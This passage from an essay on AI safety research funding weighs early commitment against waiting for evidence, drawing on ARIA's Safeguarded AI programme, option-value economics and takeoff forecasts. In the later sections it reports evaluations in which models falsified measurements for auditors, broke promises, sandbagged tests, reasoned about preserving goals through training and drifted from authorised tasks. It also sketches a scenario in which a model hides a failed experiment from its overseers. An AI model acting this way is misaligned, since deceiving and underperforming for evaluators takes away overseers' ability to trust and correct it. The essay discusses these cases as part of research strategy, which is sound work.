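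Faster AI progress thus made the £18 million unnecessary, which supports waiting, since ARIA could get for nothing what it had planned to buy. But it also left less time than ARIA had assumed for a gatekeeper to become the normal route for powerful AI. That undermined part of the reason for spending the money, and is closer to what opponents of waiting would expect.

### The second thesis

Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. Under it, the £18 million moves to the tools, and the programme will no longer train a specialised AI. The tools will now serve a wider purpose, as open-source software that any capable AI can use to produce proofs and that people can use to inspect the specifications behind them.

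One planned component is a database that accepts a new statement only with a valid proof. Another would let many agents work on separate copies and merge the results, with a warning whenever two changes contradict each other. The theory behind the tools is meant to describe systems that combine software, continuous physical processes, chance and neural networks, which would extend verification beyond the kinds of program Claude dealt with in October.

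For the applications, ARIA now wants teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, after which a separate team tries to break it. Dalrymple had said the programme turned to information technology partly because shorter timelines meant it had to make a difference sooner, and feedback comes much faster in that field. He also wanted the tools to give people good oversight of AI systems that do long, complex research tasks on their own.

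### What the early start was worth

The part of ARIA's plan that was overtaken was the most like ordinary AI development. Ord had warned of this, describing a researcher who finds that mainstream AI researchers were going to do her work anyway. The mistake was fairly cheap. ARIA had divided the award into phases and stopped before paying out the £18 million, so it lost only the cost of the proposals and some staff time.

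The mathematical languages and tools survived, as did a group of people who understood the problem well enough to redirect the money within months. If ARIA had waited until November 2025 to begin, it would have avoided the machine-learning competition, but work on the theory would have started more than a year later. That delay might have been hard to make up, because the software teams were implementing ideas that the theory teams were still working out.

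Nobody can yet tell how much the tools themselves are worth. Anthropic credits Lean, Mathlib and Prove2Me for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the library project used Rocq. None of these began as part of Safeguarded AI. Microsoft began developing Lean in the early 2010s to help people verify software, and mathematicians then spent years building Mathlib. That work later proved extremely useful to AI agents, which its developers had not planned for. This is a reason to start early on general tools, though it does not show that ARIA chose the right ones.

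The tools could also become outdated. If AI can translate 15,000 pages of group theory in 24 days, it may soon be able to write a better proof database than the one ARIA is paying for, though that wouldn't show it can also supply the missing concepts. Ammann plans to keep revising which targets she considers ambitious. One of her open questions is whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since people who can't trust an AI to help write a specification gain less from its ability to prove one.

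## When waiting for evidence pays

ARIA saved £18 million because it had not yet spent the money when Dalrymple concluded that general AI models would soon make the work unnecessary. Ord made a general case for waiting in his 2014 article on when to work against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. His main reason was that people see distant problems less clearly, so early work on those problems is less well aimed. Other things being equal, he argued, people should save their effort until the threat is closer.

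Ord also described kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, and an early correction improves all the work that follows. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to get more later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and he thought an hour spent persuading others to join the cause could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. He also included serial depth, which means that some steps must be finished before others can start. His example was a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next.

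He guessed that early research on specific risks might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. He also thought that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended favouring groundwork for a decade and doing more of the research on specific risks in later decades.

This schedule assumed a wait of something like 25 to 35 years. Ord based that on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. Transformative AI and human-level AI are not identical milestones, but the expected date has hardly moved, and twelve of the years have passed. The schedule's decade of groundwork ended in 2024. Investments also have less time to grow. At a real return of 3% a year, money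 invested today will buy only about 43% more labour in 2038.

A hundred hours of later work can easily replace one early hour if people can divide the work, but extra hours cannot shorten a series of steps that must be done in order. Ord allowed for this by advising people to leave enough time for such steps, though he could not say how many years that meant. It is also unclear how far anyone followed his advice on growth. One reader who returned to the Global Priorities Project version of the article twelve years later thought that people had repeatedly drained talent and money from efforts that were growing well.

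### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied the same problem as a choice about irreversible investments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, introduced a concept that Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The name distinguished it from an older concept of option value, which is related to risk aversion. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls the newer concept simply option value and sets out the basic model. A landowner can preserve a piece of land or build on it in each of two periods. Building is permanent, and the owner learns how valuable each use will be only when the second period begins.

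Let *a* be the land's later value if the owner preserves it and *b* its later value with a building on it. An owner who will learn nothing has to choose whichever is better on average. An owner who will learn the truth can choose whichever is better in fact. The difference is the option value:

option value = average of max(*a*, *b*) − max(average of *a*, average of *b*).

The option value of waiting is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information. Suppose the later payoff from building, *b*, is 35 for certain, while the later payoff from not building, *a*, is equally likely to be 10 or 50. An owner who won't learn *a* before choosing does best to build, and gets 35. An owner who will learn it can wait, then build if *a* is 10 and get 35, or not build if *a* is 50 and get 50, for an average of 42.5. The option value is the difference, 7.5, so building at once makes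 sense only if it brings in at least that much extra during the first period. This holds even if the owner is indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, which Fisher also summarises. Imagine a factory that costs 1,000 to build and would earn 100 this year. From next year it will earn either 150 or 50 a year for ever, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected profit of 100, so a simple calculation of costs and benefits favours it. But a firm that waits a year can see whether earnings rise and build only if they do. This gives it a 50% chance of a 650 profit, which is worth about 295 today. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) finds that, under reasonable assumptions about such projects, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

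*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the environmental and business versions of option value, which Fisher had argued are equivalent. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who preserves the land, and the business version measures the net gain from waiting. If building at once would bring the landowner an extra 3 in the first period, the information is still worth 7.5, but the net gain from waiting is only 4.5. Likewise, evidence about AI risk could be extremely valuable and still not be worth waiting for.

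### What the owner can undo

The original result requires uncertain benefits, an irreversible investment and a chance to learn. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, add that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise linearly with the amount invested. Economists disagree about how widely it holds when someone can invest a little at a time, but Narain and colleagues think the exceptions are rare.

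Their definition of flexibility applies more directly to slow research. The most flexible first step leaves the most choices open later, and doing nothing does not always achieve that. If today's choice sets an upper limit on tomorrow's, the largest choice today is the most flexible. In a forest, for example, people can preserve next year only the trees they leave standing this year.

Slow research is more like the forest than the building plot. The landowner and the factory owner can wait because the opportunity will still be there next period. But if nobody starts a six-year research agenda now, nobody can finish it six years from now, however much money they spend later. A funder who waits may avoid spending money on the wrong agenda, but may also lose years of research time.

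### Investments that take years to finish

*Investment Lags* (Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, 1996) studies a firm that has to wait between deciding to invest and starting to produce. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) restates its assumptions. The product's price rises and falls at random, by percentages that do not depend on earlier movements. The firm cannot reverse a decision to enter the market. It starts producing after a fixed lag and pays the cost of entry then. It can close whenever the price is low and enter again later, after another lag.

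A long lag weakens the case for waiting. A firm that waits for a high price before investing will have nothing to sell until years after the price rises. If it invests early and is unlucky, it can limit its losses by closing as soon as the lag ends. Sødal compares early investment to insurance against missing profits while the firm waits for completion.

Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that a moderate amount of uncertainty could even make a firm enter at a lower price than it would if it knew the future. Sødal found that a technical error had affected all their numerical results. They had confused the volatility of the price with its spread over the whole lag. His corrected figures give the price at which a firm should enter when production costs 1 a year:

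| Variance of the price changes (σ²) | No lag | Six-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 0.02 | 1.312 | 1.151 |
| 0.10 | 1.586 | 1.112 |
| 0.50 | 2.221 | 1.031 |
| 1.00 | 2.753 | 1.078 |

With a variance of 0.10, a firm that can start at once should wait for a price 55% above the level it would accept under certainty. A firm with a six-year lag should wait for a price only about 8% above that level. The lag removes most of the reason to wait, but never all of it in these figures. At a variance of 0.016, which Bar-Ilan and Strange had highlighted, the lag would need to exceed 12 years for uncertainty to push the entry price below the certainty level. Sødal thinks such lags are unlikely for the cheap project in the model. They are less unusual in alignment research, where agent foundations has run for 13 years without producing a method that works on leading AI systems.

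An electricity company is a closer comparison, because it suffers if its plant is not ready when customers need it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies such a company, which has to meet demand that grows unpredictably. Unused capacity costs it $100 per kilowatt a year, and a shortage costs $250. If a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the company build later, by about a year over the range tested, because it can fix a shortage fairly quickly and worries more about paying for an idle plant. If a plant takes eight years, more uncertainty makes it build slightly earlier, because a shortage could last for years. If future costs are not discounted, the two effects cancel exactly once construction takes longer than about ten months.

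Other assumptions give different results. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that with a long enough lag, uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that. The firms in these models also know the odds they face, but AI researchers do not. Delaney, in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studied an investor who dislikes unknown odds. Severe ignorance of the odds usually lowers the threshold for investing, but she found that with a lag it raises the threshold, which favours waiting.

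The numbers do not apply to alignment. Demand for electricity grows over time, so the company will eventually use a plant it builds early, whereas an agenda aimed at the wrong threat model may never be useful. On the other hand, the company can recover from a shortage, but research that misses its deadline cannot make up for the delay.

### A rule with three zones

The deadline makes the research problem simpler than the business one. As before, *L* is the lead time, *E* the time until the scenario evidence arrives and *D* the time until the deadline, all in years from now. Committing now works if *L* ≤ *D*, and waiting works only if *E* + *L* ≤ *D*. The latest safe starting date is therefore *D* − *L*, and deadlines fall into three zones:

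| Deadline | Commit now | Wait for the evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year *L* | Too late | Too late | Fund faster work |
| From year *L* until just before *E* + *L* | In time | Too late | Commit, if the expected benefit covers the cost |
| Year *E* + *L* or later | In time | In time and better aimed | Wait |

The middle zone is *E* years wide. If the date of the evidence is fixed, a longer lead time moves this zone later without widening it, so a slower agenda is not always a stronger candidate for early funding. The case for commitment is stronger for a twelve-year agenda than for a six-year one only if the deadline is more likely to fall in the later zone than in the earlier one.

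In a fast takeoff, however, the date of the evidence may depend on the deadline. If decisive evidence always comes two years before very powerful AI, then *E* = *D* − 2, and waiting works only for agendas that take two years or less, whether the deadline is five years away or fifty.

### An invented example

Suppose a funder is considering an agenda that takes six years and costs 10. There is a 30% chance that the threat it addresses is real. If so, a result that arrives in time is worth 100, and otherwise the agenda is worth nothing. The evidence, when it comes, will settle whether the threat is real. The funder does not know which of these two cases will happen:

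| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 60% |
| Evidence arrives | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| Deadline | Year 7 | Year 15 |

An agenda that starts now is ready in year 6, in time for either deadline. Its expected value is

0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

A funder who waits pays only if the threat turns out to be real. In the fast case the results would come in year 12, five years late, so the funder spends nothing and gains nothing. In the slow case they come in year 13, with two years to spare. The expected value of waiting is

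0.6 × 0.3 × (100 − 10) = 16.2.

Committing now is the better choice, even though the slow case is more likely than the fast one and the funder will probably pay for something nobody needs.

If the agenda takes one year instead of six, waiting works in both cases, because even in the fast case the results arrive in year 7. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 90 = 27, while committing is still worth 20. The gain of 7 is the money the funder saves by not paying for an unnecessary agenda.

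With the six-year agenda, the choice depends on the probability of the fast case, *p*. Committing now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 27(1 − *p*), so a funder should wait if they think *p* is below about 26%. A funder can therefore agree that late money would be useless in a fast takeoff and still choose to wait.

The chance of a very early deadline can also make waiting the better choice. Suppose the deadline might come in year 4, with probability *x*, and the other two cases keep their relative probabilities. Neither choice produces a result by year 4, but the funder who committed has spent the money. Committing is now worth 30(1 − *x*) − 10 and waiting is worth 16.2(1 − *x*), so committing is better only if *x* is below about 0.28. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of late 2028 for fully automated AI research, and expects the deadline soon afterwards, probably puts *x* above that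 limit. On these numbers, that person would do better to fund work that would produce results sooner than the six-year agenda.

### How well aimed early work has to be

The example assumes only mild nearsightedness. A programme that starts before the evidence arrives has an expected benefit of 30, compared with 100 for one that starts after the evidence has confirmed the threat, with enough time left. Waiting offers 16.2 and early work costs 10, so early work is better only if its benefit exceeds 26.2. If it were aimed even slightly less well, its benefit could fall below that level, and waiting would be better.

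If Ord's figure of a tenth still held, the early programme would have an expected benefit of at most 10, which would barely cover its cost, and waiting would be much better. The argument for commitment therefore depends on people seeing the problem more clearly than Ord thought they could in 2014. They probably do, since the deadlines in the example are 7 and 15 years away instead of 25 to 35, and researchers can now run experiments on systems that did not exist then. But ARIA's reason for the machine-learning award stopped applying in about a year, so it may still be right to discount work that resembles ordinary AI development as steeply as Ord did.

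A funder with enough money can start a poorly aimed programme now as a safeguard for the fast case, and pay for a better one if the evidence comes in time. Let *V* be the value of a successful agenda. At Ord's discount, the early programme is worth 0.1*V* in the fast case, which has a probability of 0.4, so its expected value is 0.04*V*. It costs 10, so it is worth adding if *V* is more than 250, or 25 times its cost.

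People who hope to prevent a catastrophe will usually think the benefits are far more than 25 times the cost, but this calculation would justify almost any research with a small chance of helping. The early programme competes with other work for money and the same few researchers, so a low-probability safeguard has to be a better use of them than the alternatives.

### When unfinished work is useful

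The rule assigns no value to a result that is incomplete at the deadline. If partial results do have value, starting late loses less. In the fast case, a funder who waits for the evidence has one year left before the deadline. If it spends the full 10 on a crash programme, waiting matches early commitment when that programme delivers about 42% of what the six-year agenda would have delivered. This seems possible for work that many people can do in parallel, but unlikely for a chain of conceptual steps.

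Partial results also reduce the risk of starting early. If four years of the six-year agenda produced two-thirds of its value, committing would beat waiting however likely the year-4 deadline was. Interpretability has been a little like this. Anthropic's researchers could use steering vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though nobody could fully explain the model. Agent foundations has produced theorems but not yet a tool for engineers, so the limit of 0.28 on *x* is more relevant to it than to interpretability.

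### When evidence comes gradually

In practice, evidence rarely arrives all at once in year 6. A funder can use weak evidence that comes earlier, and can wait for some of it without losing anything. In the fast case, the latest safe starting date is year 1, so the funder can wait a year and still meet both deadlines.

Suppose an experiment will produce a result at the end of that year. The result will be a warning 80% of the time if the threat is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the probability that the threat is real rises from 30% to about 46%, and the funder should commit. Without a warning, the probability falls to 12.5%, and the funder should wait for firmer evidence. Following this plan is worth about 22, more than committing at once or waiting for proof.

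The example also implies how much evidence the funder needs before committing. If *q* is the probability that the threat is real, committing is worth 100*q* − 10 and waiting for certainty is worth 54*q*, so the funder should commit once *q* passes about 22%. On these numbers, a funder who demands proof will wait far too long. But if a few reassuring experiments lower *q* to 15%, the funder has a good reason to stop, even without being certain that the threat is unreal.

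It is hard to know how long the funder can wait without losing anything. In the slow case it can safely start as late as year 9, but it cannot tell which case is true. It therefore has to plan around the earliest deadline it is unwilling to miss.

### When the research is itself the evidence

The land and factory owners learn by waiting, but in alignment somebody has to run the experiments, as Anthropic's researchers did when they studied the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every funder had waited for that evidence before paying for interpretability research, it would have come later or from some other method.

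Ord allowed for this by making an exception for early research that helps people decide what to work on. *A model of sequential investment* (1998), also by Bar-Ilan and Strange, reaches a related result for firms that can suspend a project between stages. When lags are long and prices very uncertain, a firm should be more willing to start the first stage, where spending is partly exploration, than to continue with the second. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* likewise treats the lag as containing an option, because an investor may be able to abandon the project before it is complete.

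Suppose the first two years of the six-year agenda cost a third of the money and reveal whether the threat is real, and the funder stops if it isn't. The expected cost falls from 10 to about 5.3, and starting now is worth about 24.7, compared with 16.2 for a funder who waits for outside evidence. Each funder would still prefer someone else to pay for the first two years, and if they all wait for that, the evidence comes late for everyone.

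Not every research agenda produces evidence about the threat it addresses. Interpretability can, because it can reveal that a model is hiding something. Formal verification can prove that a software library never crashes, but that proof is not evidence about whether AI systems will deceive people. Early work on agent foundations described possible failures, but its theorems provide little evidence about which one will occur. Funders of those last two agendas would mostly have to learn about the threat from other research.

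## What waiting costs if AI progress speeds up suddenly

In the invented example, the funder gets one year's warning in the fast case. In a real fast takeoff, the amount of warning would depend on what evidence about the scenario the funder is waiting for. That evidence could be deception found in AI models, failures of the methods developers use to train them, or measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

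### When each kind of evidence would appear

Weak evidence of deception already exists. Apollo Research, which tests models before their release, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements, broke explicit promises and deliberately did badly on tests so that nobody would remove its abilities. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed such tendencies less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, so deception has not simply risen with each new model. Stronger evidence would be a highly capable system that deceives people to pursue its own long-term goals, which nobody can observe until such a system exists. That system might exist for years before the deadline in a slow takeoff, but for months in a fast one.

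Failures of training methods have the same problem. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that many of the most serious failures might arise only in systems near human level. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably have to stop and reconsider several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. If a large run takes three months, a one-year takeoff has room for at most four in a row.

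The speed-up of AI research is likely to show earlier, and people can put a number on it. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster a developer's software engineers work with AI than without it. If the speed-up today is *u*₀, and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the speed-up is

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

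Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today and a doubling time of five months. He expects a speed-up of about 20 at the "automated coder" milestone, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The formula then gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months.

The starting value is very uncertain. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the milestone is about 44 months away if the starting value is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4. The doubling time matters just as much. If it were 20 months instead of five, a speed-up of 2 would take seven years to reach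 20. A single measurement of 2 is therefore consistent with either a fast or a slow takeoff, and only a series of measurements can distinguish them.

| Evidence | One-year takeoff | Takeoff of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in models | Disputed cases years ahead, clear ones perhaps only in the last months | Clear cases several generations of models ahead |
| Failed training methods | Time for a few new training runs | Time for many runs, and for outsiders to repeat them |
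| Speed-up of AI research | From 2 to 20 in perhaps a year or two | The same rise over most of a decade |

The table is a rough guide, because nobody has observed either kind of takeoff.

### Forecasts of the date

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. His median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By mid-2026 he was estimating the coding milestone in three ways, based on the coding speed-up, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. The results were nearly the same, which made him slightly more confident. His group also found that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

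Others forecast later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The paper's author objected that changing one disputed parameter could move the larger model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since reduced their reliance on that parameter by giving most weight to the coding speed-up. They also say their forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

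A funder who knew when coding would be automated still would not know how long the rest of the takeoff would last. The group's model used to leave out the time developers need to retrain their systems after finding a better algorithm. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters suspects that the model still omits other steps in AI research that must happen one after another, and so gives a 25% chance that such steps will prevent a takeoff of less than six months.

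### No fire alarm

Early evidence helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign of approaching AGI would make it socially safe to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

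Yudkowsky expected every sign of AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke without a fire alarm. Even the people who build a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. When a machine does something impressive, people can also conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

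His historical examples are all of technology that came sooner than experts expected, but forecasters have also predicted technology too early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. I. J. Good projected in 1970 that an intelligent machine would arrive in about 1993. The record gives good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that AI usually comes early.

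One of the essay's predictions now looks wrong. Yudkowsky thought the heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing the danger when AGI was almost complete, but Amodei has publicly forecast something close to AGI for 2026 or 2027. People can now say AGI may be near without looking foolish, though they still disagree about when it will come and what would prove it. Yudkowsky listed three signs that sceptics had said would convince them, including an AI that seems smart in conversation. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader asked in a comment on the essay whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI or whether that impression was wrong.

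Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Institutions could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary sign and train themselves to respond to it. A funder can do this without anyone else's agreement, for example by promising to release money when the coding speed-up reaches 5. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the money would be released about 11 months before the automated coder arrives. This would be useful for research that takes a year, but a trigger for a six-year agenda would have to rely on evidence that most people still find weak. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the end of Yudkowsky's essay, where he warns that people who cannot act under this uncertainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

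### A takeoff that lasts a year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a very fast takeoff in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had considered 2027 close to the single most likely year for the takeoff, though Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. He added that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander imagines the world going from basically normal to controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two.

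To see what a funder could do in that time, consider a hypothetical takeoff that begins in January 2035 and ends in December. In January, a leading developer reaches the automated coder milestone but keeps its measurements private. By April, it has trained a new model using improvements that its AI systems found. An outside auditor discovers that the model hid a failed experiment from its overseers. Some researchers regard this as the first clear case of an AI protecting its own goals, while others think an artificial test caused the behavior. Repeating the auditor's work takes until the end of May.

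A funder who has been waiting for such a case is now convinced. ARIA gave applicants three and a half months to prepare full proposals for its machine-learning award. An emergency fund might cut that to one month, so new teams start work in July. In September the developer begins the training run that will produce superintelligence in December. After that, the company might still stop the run because of a research finding, but it can no longer use one to change the run's design.

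The new teams have had two months, less than 3% of the time a six-year agenda needs. The developer's own safety researchers have had perhaps five months, because they already had access to the model. But a funder who committed to the agenda in December 2026 would have had results by the end of 2032, two years before the takeoff began.

If the takeoff instead started just after the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, and lasted a year, the same agenda would be about three years late.

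### What late money can buy

A late funder can rent computing power within days if any is available, but it may not be, since AI developers would be bidding for the same chips. More chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment would still take as long.

Engineers are also fairly easy to find. Shah and colleagues report that people signed up 6.8 million times for AI-related courses on Coursera in 2023. Few of those students could lead a research agenda, but many could write tests, collect data or repeat someone else's experiment. In the invented takeoff, it would be well worth paying fifty teams to check whether other models also hid their failures.

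Experienced alignment researchers take much longer to train. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, runs for about three months, so people with good technical training could learn enough to assist before a one-year takeoff was over. But they would need supervision. If 40 experienced researchers each spent a third of their time teaching three newcomers, the field would gain 120 beginners but lose the equivalent of about 13 full-time experts during those months.

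Funding that comes late also cannot buy a record of how a method performs across generations of models. If a lie detector raises no false alarms in 300 honest cases, a developer can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and a large enough cluster can run those cases in an afternoon. But to learn whether the detector still works on later generations of models, the developer has to build each one in turn. Even an early start doesn't guarantee that a method will keep working, because one that worked on five generations may fail on the sixth.

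Developers then have to fit a method into the way they train and release models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers took two years to go from finding readable features in a small language model to testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though they worked inside the company that built it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research is not enough by itself, and that an organisation also needs the institutional knowledge to bring new findings into real systems quickly. People mostly gain that knowledge by doing the work on one model after another.

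The research steps that must be done in sequence are the hardest to speed up with late funding, because adding people cannot shorten them. Once the takeoff has begun, money helps only if few of these steps remain or if AI systems can do them much faster than people.

### Anthropic's plan for three scenarios

Anthropic's 2023 strategy does not depend on one account of the danger. The company had found it hard to predict the behaviour of even the next AI systems, so it described three broad scenarios:

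- In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient.
- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system far more capable than people. Anthropic's task would then be to gather convincing evidence of this and help prevent dangerous development.

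Anthropic spread its research across these possibilities and expected to adjust its resources rapidly as it learned more. It reasonably wanted to avoid spending years on a problem that existed only in theory, or missing one that only large models would reveal. For example, researchers had long worried on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck on poor solutions during training, but this mattered much less than they expected.

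Anthropic also thought the evidence might come late. It wrote that signs of the pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", so it would assume that it might be in that scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary. A model that passes very hard tests might be safe, or it might be an excellent deceiver. Anthropic thought it was nearly impossible to tell the two apart by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, but it called interpretability a big, risky bet.

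Anthropic funded a slow research agenda before anyone could show it was necessary, partly to find out which scenario was real. Its ability to adjust is most doubtful in the harder part of the intermediate scenario, where it thought interpretability might be the best hope. If Anthropic discovered a year before the deadline that it was in that position, it could move hundreds of people and many chips to interpretability, but it could not recover the years of research it had missed. Learning late that the pessimistic scenario was real would do less harm to research, because the right response would be to stop, but it would leave governments very little time to agree on how to do so.

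### Google DeepMind's "anytime" methods

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They therefore favoured "anytime" methods, which a developer can quickly add to the way it already builds AI. Examples are better human oversight with AI help, and monitoring that limits the damage if a model is misaligned. They left out more exploratory foundational work, which they thought could take many years but might make AI safer in the end.

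This is sensible for a company that may need working safeguards within four years. It also agrees with the rule that a very early deadline favours faster work. Shah and colleagues described what a leading developer should have ready and did not argue that everyone else should give up slower research. But if many funders copied them and AI took until 2040, nobody would have used the extra decade for the work that needed it.

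They also assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities will not make a large jump as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They make no assumption about how fast those inputs will grow in calendar time.

The researcher Tom Davidson's median forecast was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20% of human cognitive work to nearly all of it. During that time, effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) would grow ten-thousandfold, or tenfold every nine months on average. If the same growth took one year, each tenfold step would last three months. AI's abilities would develop just as continuously, but developers would have a third of the time to test each new level, find problems and fix them.

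Shah and colleagues accept that people could not keep up with a sudden speed-up unaided, and they think AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of safety research. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for future work. In a one-year takeoff, that work would have to start and finish within months.

### Does the evidence of 2026 distinguish the scenarios?

One reply to the argument against waiting is that the evidence has already been arriving all year. In October, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning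 could preserve bad goals.

An observation distinguishes two threat models only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will hide goals of its own. If the GLM-5.3 finding had a 90% chance of appearing if AI will hide such goals and a 70% chance otherwise, it should raise the funder's estimate to only about 36%. If the second chance were 10% instead, the estimate should rise to 79%. These percentages are invented, but the GLM-5.3 finding does seem closer to the first, weaker kind of evidence, because a model that sincerely wants to please its developers might reason in the same way.

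OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also ambiguous. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. The case shows that current training methods can fail on a leading model, but also that tests can catch such a failure before release, as one would hope if the danger is mostly visible.

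OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it behaves better, that is good news about training if OpenAI removed the fault, but bad news if the model has become better at recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

Reassuring results have a similar limit. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo judged two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Those judgements depended on what the models could do, so they provide little evidence about more capable successors.

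The evidence about pace has been more informative. A funder who thought in 2023 that AI would not speed up AI research for decades has good reason to change plans. But a funder can learn that the deadline is near and still be unsure which danger to prepare for, which leaves little time to choose between slow research agendas. The 2026 evidence is good enough to justify funding several of these agendas, though it is too weak to show which one will be needed.

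### Moving the deadline

It does less harm if evidence arrives late when governments or companies can postpone very powerful AI. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

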